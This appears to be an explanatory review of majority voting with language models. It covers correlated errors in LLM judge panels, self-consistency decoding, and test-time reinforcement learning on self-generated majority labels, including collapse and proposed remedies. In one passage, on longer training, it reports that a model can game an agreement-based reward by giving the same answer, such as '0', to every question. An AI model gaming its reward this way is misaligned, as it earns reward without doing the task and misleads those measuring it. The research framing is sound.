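Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies to judges who choose independently between two answers and are each right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the jury grows. With p = 0.6, a jury of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. If p is below one half, accuracy approaches zero.

Correlated errors put a limit on this improvement. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyzes a model in which each judge's errors depend partly on a random influence that affects everyone and partly on individual luck. If each judge has an error rate e below one half, and ρ is the correlation between the judges' underlying tendencies to err, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

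Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. With e = 20 percent, the majority's error rate is 4.3 percent for ρ = 0.24 and 18.1 percent for ρ = 0.85. Most of the correlations that *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured between language models from different families were in this range. An unlimited number of such models would therefore keep between 21 and 90 percent of a single model's errors.

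*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2016) argues that the jury theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. Jurors who hear the same evidence may be independent given that evidence. But if the evidence is misleading, each juror is probably wrong about this case, and a larger jury is even more likely to convict the wrong person.

### How independent are language models?

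Developers often use panels of language models to judge other models' answers, in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models might exceed these baselines. But models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

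A common summary is the effective number of judges,

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ̄],

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. The panel was 72.0 percent accurate, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member and about 94 percent if the errors had been independent. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time instead of the expected 99.99 percent. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 models were worth only about two judges on similar tasks.

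These tasks may exaggerate the problem. The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of Kohli's items came from those on which people disagreed most. If the models all interpret "contradiction" differently from the annotators, their shared errors may reflect a different definition of the word. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. It lists unstated conventions and shared training among the possible causes but could not separate them.

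Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked more recent models which of two responses was better. The table shows results on 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy (%) | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3 |
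| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0 |
| All eleven | 11 | 78 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5 |

The strongest models shared the most errors, although they came from three different companies. Some overlap would be expected on hard questions, but adjusting for each question's difficulty for the open-weight models barely changed the correlations. Errors were much less correlated between frontier and open-weight models, averaging 0.07. Adding the open-weight models to the six frontier models therefore doubled the effective number of judges, but the three strongest models were still more accurate on their own. The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

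The three-judge formula could overestimate accuracy when the judges' errors are correlated. Suppose three judges are each 92 percent accurate and every pair has an error correlation of 0.56. Each pair then agrees on about 93.5 percent of the questions. From this agreement, the formula estimates that each judge is about 97 percent accurate, which understates their error rate by more than half.

### Correcting for shared errors

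Better ways of combining votes help only a little if they still assume that the judges are independent. Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. The assumption can also fail for repeated answers from one model. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that assuming independence between such answers led to an underestimate of the total error rate in all 42 settings tested.

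Choosing different judges can help more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. On all four of their datasets, this made the errors more diverse and raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They needed labels to find these replacements.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead models the shared causes of error directly. The method separates the judges' scores into several hidden factors, one of which should be the true quality of an answer, while others might be its length or style. On 12 benchmarks, it reduced errors by up to 26.8 percent compared with existing ways of combining scores. But the separation doesn't show which factor is quality. For numerical scores, the method chooses the factor that accounts for the most variation shared across the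 judges, which would be the wrong one if the judges agreed mostly because they preferred long answers. Where that is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest, among other options, using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor.

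## When is a model's most common answer correct?

A developer with only one language model can still hold a vote by asking it the same question many times. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the program always picks the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding, the answer will be the same every time. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, the reasoning and the answer can differ between attempts. Self-consistency decoding samples many answers in this way and returns the most frequent one.

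Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for problems that take several steps. The prompt contains a few worked examples, so the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The program samples m responses, extracts the final answers a₁, …, a_m, and returns the answer a that maximizes

1(a₁ = a) + … + 1(a_m = a),

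where each term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The vote ignores the reasoning itself. It needs no labels or extra training, but the answers must be easy to compare, like numbers or option letters.

The method relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones. The table shows accuracy in percent for PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022.

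| Benchmark | One greedy answer | Most common of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| StrategyQA (yes-no questions) | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2 | 88.7 |

Voting has less room to improve newer models. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared single answers with votes over eight answers, using open models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, models that reason at length before answering were 95 to 96 percent accurate without voting and gained 1.1 points from it. The other models started between 84 and 90 percent and gained 3.5 points. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors. It had removed 41 percent of PaLM's errors on GSM8K, though with five times as many samples.

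### What more samples can settle

For a fixed model and question, let q(a) be the probability that a response ends in the answer a, whatever reasoning leads there. Responses are sampled independently, so as their number grows, the share with answer a approaches q(a), and the most common answer converges to the one with the highest q(a). This is the model's most probable answer, but it may not be the correct one.

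This independence is weaker than the three-judge formula requires. Across a list of questions, samples from one model tend to be wrong together, because a question too hard for one sample is probably too hard for the next.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time. In the first case, it gives each of twelve wrong answers 5 percent of the time. In the second, it gives one wrong answer 45 percent of the time and three others 5 percent each. The table shows how often the vote is correct, in percent, with ties settled at random.

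| Samples | Scattered errors | One popular error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 85 | 43 |
| 40 | over 99 | 37 |
| 100 | over 99 | 29 |
| 1,000 | over 99 | 4 |

As the number of samples grows, the vote becomes almost certain to be right if the errors are scattered, but almost certain to be wrong if one error is more common than the right answer. Accuracy in the last column rises slightly at first because ten samples are enough to outvote the three rare errors. It then falls because the popular error's small lead is more likely to decide the vote when there are more samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) correctly notes that the vote can still be right when the model is right only 30 percent of the time, if its errors are diverse. But it also lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of the method, which is false when one error is more common than the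 right answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error. Either the model's most probable answer is wrong, or the sample happens to favor a different answer from the most probable one. For a question with two possible answers, where the model is right with probability ρ, the chance of the second problem with m samples is at most

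exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

If ρ is 0.6, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most 44 percent for 41 samples (the true figure is about 10 percent) and at most 0.03 percent for 401. If ρ is 0.4, the same limits apply to the chance that the vote is right, since only an unrepresentative sample could then produce the correct answer. More samples don't help when the model's most common answer is wrong, and Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that in general nobody can detect this without outside information.

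### Higher averages, worse answers

Voting pushes the accuracy on each question toward 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a model is right half the time on four questions, where its errors are spread over several answers, and 20 percent of the time on six others, where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. A single sample is right 32 percent of the time on average. A vote over a very large number of samples gets the first four questions right and the other six wrong, which raises the average to 40 percent but lowers accuracy on most of the questions.

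In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found this pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 34.2 to 36.9 percent, but lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions. For Llama 3 8B, the average rose from 27.3 to 31.3 percent, while accuracy fell on 65.7 percent of the questions. Qwen's largest loss on a single question was 47 percentage points, and its largest gain was 66.

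These percentages overstate the harm because they count every loss, however small. A question counts as worse even if voting only reduces the model's accuracy on it from 2 percent to 0. Still, the gain in the average isn't very reliable. On the 151 questions Bahuguna had set aside to test the prediction, Qwen's average stayed at 31.8 percent.

Both models are small and old, and their starting accuracy is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Stronger models have fewer questions on which a wrong answer is the most common, but the same arithmetic applies to those questions.

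### Why some errors scatter

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of making an error at each step of a ten-step calculation. It will finish without an error about 60 percent of the time. The other attempts go wrong at different steps and in different ways, so they usually end in different numbers, and the correct answer is by far the most common.

Repeating the same misreading tends to produce the same wrong answer. If a jacket costs $80 after a 20 percent discount, its original price was $100. Anyone who mistakenly adds 20 percent to the sale price gets $96 if they do the arithmetic correctly, so careful calculation makes these wrong answers more uniform. Misconceptions also lead to repeated wrong answers, because a model that has learned a popular false belief can reach it through many lines of reasoning. Multiple-choice questions make wrong answers more likely to match because there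 are only a few wrong options.

Althoubi measured this concentration as the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, this probability is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

If three of five wrong samples give $96 and the other two each give a different number, C is 6/20, or 0.3. The table shows the average C, in percent, for Qwen3 32B, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning using the same weights.

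| Benchmark | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (hard competition math) | 9.6 | 19.3 |
| MATH-500 | 29.7 | 48.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 59.0 | 77.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 60.9 | 74.4 |

Wrong answers match each other far more often on the multiple-choice tests, and the small number of options explains only part of this. If the model chose evenly among the wrong options, two wrong answers would match 11 percent of the time on MMLU-Pro and 33 percent on GPQA Diamond.

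Long reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. Reasoning also leaves fewer and harder problems unsolved, which could explain the similarity, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without long reasoning. The effect remained in all nine comparisons with enough data. A plausible explanation is that checking its work helps a model correct random slips but not misunderstandings.

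The remaining wrong majorities are therefore stronger, but there are fewer of them. When the model reasoned at length, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent on average. According to Althoubi, the two effects roughly cancel, so voting removed the same fraction of errors in both groups of models on MATH-500.

### How often is the majority wrong?

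Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, report that the share of questions with a wrong majority "rises sharply with difficulty". A single answer from Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, a very small math model they tested, is right 32.7 percent of the time on MATH-500, 28.6 percent on AMC, and 7.7 percent on AIME 2024, which is a harder competition than AMC.

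The rise occurs even though errors on AIME are the most scattered in the table above. The correct answer wins only if it is more common than each wrong answer, and a model that gives the correct answer so rarely will often fall short of that.

The rate also depends on the model. Althoubi's figures imply that the majority was wrong on about 3 or 4 percent of MATH-500 for the models that reason at length, and on roughly 6 to 12 percent for the others. On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna's reported averages imply that the vote was wrong about 63 percent of the time for Qwen2.5 7B and 69 percent for Llama 3 8B. A wrong-majority rate therefore describes one model on one set of questions, and it is likely to rise on harder questions.

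### Choosing an answer and judging confidence

People use agreement to choose an answer, which works if the correct answer is the most common one. They also use it to estimate how likely that answer is to be right, which requires the vote to be more accurate on questions where agreement is higher. Neither condition implies the other. The correct winner in the first voting example has 40 percent of the votes, while the wrong winner in the second has 45 percent. The lead over the runner-up shows how likely the result is to change with more samples, but a wrong answer can also have a large lead.

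Bahuguna found that Qwen2.5 7B's majority answer was right 52.5 percent of the time on the GPQA Diamond questions where the model agreed with itself most. Llama 3 8B's majority answer was right 28.6 percent of the time on such questions, less often than on the questions where it agreed with itself least. Larger models can have this problem too. Althoubi describes a 2026 study by Ding in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80 percent of its samples agreed. The 48 percent figure is approximate because the data came from students' separate runs, which didn't record the exact model version.

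Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when to vote. The rule drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least 75 percent agreed, and otherwise held a vote over 64. With Qwen, this reduced the number of samples to about 40 per question but didn't improve accuracy, which was 36.8 percent, compared with 36.9 percent for always using 64. There was room to improve, since using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would have given 48.6 percent, although part of that figure is luck because the same samples determined both the choice and the score.

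A vote can also give confident responses more weight. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2022, weighting each response by the probability the model assigned it, adjusted for length. The weighted vote was 74.1 percent accurate on GSM8K, compared with 74.4 percent for an equal vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an equal vote after correcting for the number of tests. The weighted and equal votes chose the same answer 98.5 percent of the time.

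A confidence measure can help identify hard questions without improving a vote, which has to choose between answers to the same question. Bahuguna measured how much more probable Qwen's chosen option letter was than the next most probable one. Across different questions, correct responses had a large margin slightly more often than incorrect ones, but among responses to the same question there was no clear difference. Even in responses that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically more than 700 million times as probable as any other. Qwen had already written out its reasoning before it chose a letter, so the margin mostly shows that the letter follows from that reasoning.

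### Grouping answers by meaning

Free-form answers are harder to count, because ten correct answers may use ten different wordings. Semantic entropy is a measure of uncertainty that first groups the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers typically belong to the same group if each implies the other. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c).

If a model answers ten times and gives a different birth year for an obscure poet each time, the entropy H of those years is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If all ten answers give the same year, H is 0, even if each is worded differently.

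H is also 0 if the model wrongly answers ten times, in different words, that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The researchers who developed semantic entropy designed it to detect errors that change arbitrarily between samples, and they acknowledged that it doesn't address systematic ones.

In a 2025 study that Althoubi summarizes, Tan and colleagues measured the size of this blind spot. They drew fifteen samples per question and separated the errors that the model made every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied, meaning that it usually rated wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. Its AUROC for consistent errors was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Consistent errors were no rarer in larger models and were sometimes more common.

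### Breaking up a false majority

Changing the distribution might remove a popular error that more samples from the same distribution can't. One test is to shuffle the options in a multiple-choice question, since a model may choose an option for its position in the list rather than its content. In Ding's study, shuffling lowered the majority answer's accuracy from 50 to 29 percent. Part of the original agreement therefore depended on the order of the options, which voting can't reveal if every sample uses the same order.

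Combining models can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each give the correct answer 40 percent of the time and a popular wrong answer 45 percent of the time, so each model's most common answer is wrong. If their popular wrong answers differ, an equal mixture of their samples contains the correct answer 40 percent of the time and each of those wrong answers only about 22.5 percent, so the correct answer becomes the most common. If they share the same wrong answer, mixing changes nothing. Kim and colleagues found correlated errors across companies, which makes shared wrong answers common. Rewording a question or translating it into another language would also help if the most popular mistake changes while the correct answer stays the same.

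Another option is to replace the majority's answer when some other check disagrees with it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compares more reasoning by the same model, reasoning by a different model, and running a program as checks on competition math answers. It counts the wrong answers each check corrects separately from the right answers it spoils. A check that corrects 8 answers out of 100 and spoils 3 has the same net gain as one that corrects 20 and spoils 15, but the second spoils five times as many right answers. With programs, the study found that settings with similar gains in accuracy spoiled different numbers of correct answers.

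## What happens when a model is trained on its own majority answer?

Voting chooses among a model's answers without changing the model. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, also trains the model on the result. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that responses with high rewards become more likely. The reward usually depends on whether a response matches a known answer, but TTRL uses the majority answer instead. It repeats four steps:

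1. Sample 64 responses to a question and find their most common final answer.
2. Treat that answer as a pseudo-label, giving a reward of 1 to responses that match it and 0 to the rest.
3. Adjust the model to make the rewarded responses more likely.
4. Sample again from the changed model, which may produce a different pseudo-label.

The model trains on the test questions without their answers. The table shows the accuracy of a single response, in percent, before and after training.

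| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math 7B on one benchmark also improved its accuracy on the others. On MATH-500, it did nearly as well as when it trained on the correct answers. The models can also become more accurate than the majority vote they started from. On AMC, single responses from the trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B were more than 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote over 16 responses.

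Some of the gain probably has little to do with better mathematical reasoning. Before training, the 1.5B model correctly answered only 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems, but 36.3 percent of the medium ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to the limit of 3,072, and training shortened them to 624. The original model may often have failed to finish or to state its answer clearly, and voting can correct this because unfinished responses don't share an answer.

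### Useful rewards from wrong labels

On AIME 2024, the first pseudo-labels for Qwen2.5-Math 7B were right only 37 percent of the time, but 92 percent of the rewards matched what correct labels would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 12, and ten responses give 15 three times, 12 once, and six other numbers once each. The vote picks 15, which is wrong, but the six other numbers are also wrong and still get a reward of 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

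This measure overstates how good the rewards are. In this example, every response that gets a 1 is wrong and the only correct response gets a 0, so training on this question still favors 15. The benefit has to come from questions with correct labels, or from lessons that apply to many questions, such as how to finish a solution. A 2026 analysis by Wilson and colleagues suggests that mistaken rewards on different questions can also partly cancel out, because they push the model in inconsistent directions.

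He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether training a model on errors can help it on other problems. They trained a small model on six problems, one at a time, rewarding confident responses instead of majority answers. The response with the highest reward was mostly wrong, but the model still went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set. Those two may have been unusually easy to correct, since they were the same two that had switched from wrong to right in an earlier experiment when the model trained on them directly.

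### How a wrong majority grows

In the earlier voting example, a model gave the correct answer 40 percent of the time, one popular wrong answer 45 percent of the time, and three others 5 percent each. Suppose each training step doubles the weight of the leading answer and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. A share p becomes

p′ = 2p / (1 + p).

The table shows the shares in percent. In the last row, included for comparison, the correct answer starts at 40 percent and twelve wrong answers start at 5 percent each.

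| Answer | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular wrong answer | 45 | 62 | 77 | 87 | 99.9 |
| Correct answer, behind it | 40 | 28 | 17 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Correct answer, scattered errors | 40 | 57 | 73 | 84 | 99.9 |

The same procedure raises accuracy to almost 100 percent in one case and reduces it to almost zero in the other. After ten steps the model is equally consistent in both cases, so its consistency can't be used to detect the mistake.

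He and colleagues derive the general form of this update. If training maximizes the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current model, the best possible result of one step is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Doubling corresponds to β ≈ 1.44, although a real training step makes only part of this change. The growth also depends on measuring the penalty from the current model, which changes at each step. If the penalty were measured from the original model with the same β, the wrong answer would stop growing at 62 percent.

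Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that if training rewards the most frequent sampled answer, the probability of the model's most probable answer converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model still receives higher and higher rewards for giving it. The proof assumes that any penalty for changing the model is small, and that the model has a separate adjustable number for every possible output. Real networks don't meet the second assumption, because changing one output also changes others.

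He and colleagues prove a similar theorem, in which the majority answer never changes and its share rises at every step. They conclude that the share approaches 100 percent at a geometric rate. These two conditions aren't quite enough, since a share that rises from 50 to 55 to 57.5 percent, with each gain half the last, never passes 60 percent. The conclusion holds if each update goes a fixed fraction of the way toward its best possible result.

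### A race that ends early

With a limited number of samples, the most frequent answer isn't always the most probable one, so the runner-up can take the lead early in training. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens. When two answers start close together and each answer has its own adjustable number, the runner-up wins with probability of about

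1 − Φ(g / (s√η)).

Here g is the log of the ratio of the two answers' initial probabilities, η is the size of a training step, and s measures how much sampling noise affects which answer wins. Φ is the bell-curve function from the formula for large juries. In one simulation with eight samples per step, the runner-up won 30 percent of the time. By this formula, steps a quarter as large would reduce that to about 15 percent. Smaller steps therefore make the initial leader more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

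In a network, the answers share parameters, so reducing the probability of an unpopular answer can also reduce the probability of a leading one. A formula that ignores this effect matched the real outcomes only when Hwang and colleagues entered training steps 12 to 40 times as large as the actual ones. A better version uses the connections between answers, measured before training begins.

The tests of these predictions used three models and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. A question counted as decided once an answer reached 95 percent. The predictions, fixed before training, forecast the winning answers better than a standard statistical model fitted to the outcomes themselves. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the leading one on any of the 1,792 decided questions. The calculation predicts which answer will win but not whether that answer is correct.

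Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual questions through training. On the MATH-500 questions that Llama 3.2 3B ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer initially received about 58 percent of the votes, but almost none by the last third of training. They call the early period, when a correct answer still has enough support to recover, the "extinction window."

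Across three models and two benchmarks, the models could already solve 44.5 percent of the questions before training and still solved them afterward. They got worse on 21.6 percent and learned to solve only 0.7 percent from scratch. Lin and colleagues conclude that the reported gains are mostly an "illusion of learning".

Comparing the two percentages exaggerates the damage, because going from no ability to a reliable solution is a much stricter test than losing some accuracy. Users also benefit when a model reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent even though it got worse on 53.8 percent of the questions. The harm was much smaller in a stronger model, Qwen3 4B, which got worse on only 0.8 percent of them.

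### What happens with more data and longer training

He et al. trained Qwen3 1.7B on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, and tested it on separate competition problems. At first, training on majority answers worked as well as training on correct ones, or better. Then the model's accuracy fell even as it agreed with itself more often. They also tried four other rewards based on the model's own confidence, and varied the number of samples, the penalty for changing the model, and other settings. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

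The form of the collapse depends on the reward. A reward that multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a response favors short responses, so the model learned to answer too briefly. A reward based on the model's average uncertainty per word led it to repeat predictable text. The model deteriorated more slowly with majority voting, but it can exploit that reward too, because answering "0" to every question produces perfect agreement and earns the full reward.

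The single-question analysis does not explain why a model would collapse to giving the same answer to different questions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this collapse to the parameters that questions share. Training on one question also changes the answers to others, and these changes can add up if they point in the same direction. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse again. Larger training sets generally made collapse worse, but the study also found that growing confidence can carry over between questions and stop additional data from causing collapse.

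Training on small datasets was safer in He and colleagues' experiments, and avoided collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned models on labels the models had generated themselves, and prevented a similar collapse by generating the labels only once. TTRL instead keeps generating new labels, so it can correct early mistakes but can also reinforce them.

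### Which errors show up in the samples?

As in ordinary voting, a narrow lead in the samples suggests that the winner could change. Lin and colleagues track the flip rate, or how often the majority answer changes between training steps. It rose while answers were competing and fell before accuracy visibly dropped, so it can serve as a warning that requires no labels. Some forms of collapse are also easy to notice, such as repetitive text or the same answer to every question.

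Answer counts alone cannot distinguish a stable wrong majority from a correct one. Suppose two questions each get answer A in 77 percent of responses and answer B in 17 percent. If A is correct for the first question and B for the second, the counts are identical, so no rule based on them can accept A for the first and reject it for the second. The flip rate cannot distinguish the cases either, because it falls whether the model settles on the correct answer or a wrong one.

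The analysis of majority-vote pseudo-labels by Wang and colleagues carries this distinction into training. For questions with two possible answers, it shows that

expected loss ≤ loss on the pseudo-labels + α + e^(−2mγ²) + estimation error.

Here α is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong, m is the number of samples per question, and γ is the smallest distance between the model's chance of being right and 50 percent. More samples shrink the third term and more training data shrinks the last, but neither reduces α. The bound applies to the model that produced the labels, so α can rise or fall after an update.

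PC-Dr.DPO therefore targets only the errors due to sampling. When the vote is close, it makes the update more cautious by concentrating on comparisons that the model already ranks the same way as the pseudo-label. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But it treats the winner of a decisive vote as correct even when that answer is wrong.

### Evidence from outside the model

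Liao and colleagues add evidence by running code. In their method, T³RL, a second language model turns the reasoning in each response into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the response's answer, that response gets extra votes. Suppose 45 of 100 responses give the popular wrong answer and 40 give the correct one. If the code confirms 5 of the wrong responses and 30 of the correct ones, and each confirmed response counts twice, the correct answer wins by 70 votes to 50.

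In tests of five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, average accuracy over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 was 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than with plain TTRL. With Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, the gain was 0.2 points on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and at least 2 points on the three harder ones.

Running code can catch arithmetic mistakes but may miss a misunderstanding of the question. In the earlier discount problem, a program that adds 20 percent to the sale price of $80 will confirm the wrong answer of $96. Checking the answer against the question is more reliable. For example, a computer can test a proposed solution to an integral by comparing numerical values, regardless of how the model reached that solution. He and colleagues point out that such checks don't become less reliable as the model changes. But they aren't available for every question, and someone still has to specify correctly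 what to check.

### Reusing the model's own signals

Several other methods extract more information from the same responses. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses the model's confidence in individual words, while *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the whole distribution of answers instead of only the most common one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) requires a strong majority before labeling an answer correct, and also labels some answers wrong. These signals help only if they tend to differ between correct and incorrect answers.

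Zhang and colleagues measured which of the sampled final answers a model considered most likely at each step of a solution. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model already favored the response's own final answer at 82 percent of the steps in correct responses, but at only 24 percent in incorrect ones. Their method, CoVo, rewards responses that move steadily toward their final answer. Three models trained this way on separate math questions scored only 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on MATH-500 than when trained with majority voting, or one or two problems out of 500. A model with a firm misconception might also move steadily toward a wrong answer, and averages over all errors don't show how often that happens.

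Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, combine confidence with the similarity between responses. Their method links responses that give the same answer, with stronger links when the wording of their reasoning is similar and the model was confident in both. It then looks for the group with the strongest mutual support, starting from the vote counts. Without the confidence scores, n correct responses can defeat a larger group of m wrong ones only if

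average link in the correct group > [(m − 1)/(n − 1)] × average link in the wrong group,

assuming that all links within a group are equally strong. For 8 correct responses against 24 wrong ones, the correct group's links must be about 3.3 times as strong. Confidence lowers this requirement when the correct responses are more confident, and raises it when the wrong ones are.

Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for TTRL. On the three math-specialized models, the average gains were 19.9 points for TTRL, 19.8 with similarity alone, 20.4 with confidence alone, and 21.6 with CoRE, which combines the two. The combination didn't always help. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B scored 23.6 percent with CoRE and 27.6 percent with TTRL. The 7B version scored 28.7 percent with CoRE and 36.2 percent with confidence alone.

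Lin and colleagues use the history of the votes instead. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the rewards while the majority answer is changing, and gives a small reward to any other answer that at least a quarter of the responses reach. It also skips some updates when a contested question suddenly appears settled. They compared it with SCOPE, an earlier method that weights the steps of a solution by confidence. The table shows how each remedy changed accuracy relative to plain TTRL, in percentage points.

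| Method | Information it adds to the vote | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| T³RL | results of running code | +1.5 to +2.9 (five models) | misread or uncheckable questions |
| SCOPE | confidence at each step | −0.3 to +5.5 (three models) | confident errors |
| CoVo | whether the steps favor the final answer | +0.2 to +0.4 (three models, MATH-500) | misconceptions that lead steadily to an answer |
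| CoRE | confidence and similar reasoning | +1.3 (average of 42 combinations) | overconfident errors |
| TTRL-Guard | earlier votes | +2.1 to +5.1 (three models) | stable wrong majorities |

These figures don't show which remedy is best, because the studies used different models and benchmarks. The gain from running code doesn't stand out, even though it is the only one of the five remedies that adds outside evidence. An average score also doesn't show whether a method corrected wrong majorities or stabilized close votes. The baseline varies between studies too. On MATH-500 with Llama 3.2 3B, one study reported 57.3 percent for TTRL-Guard and 52.1 percent for TTRL, but Zuo and colleagues had reported 61.6 percent for TTRL with that model.
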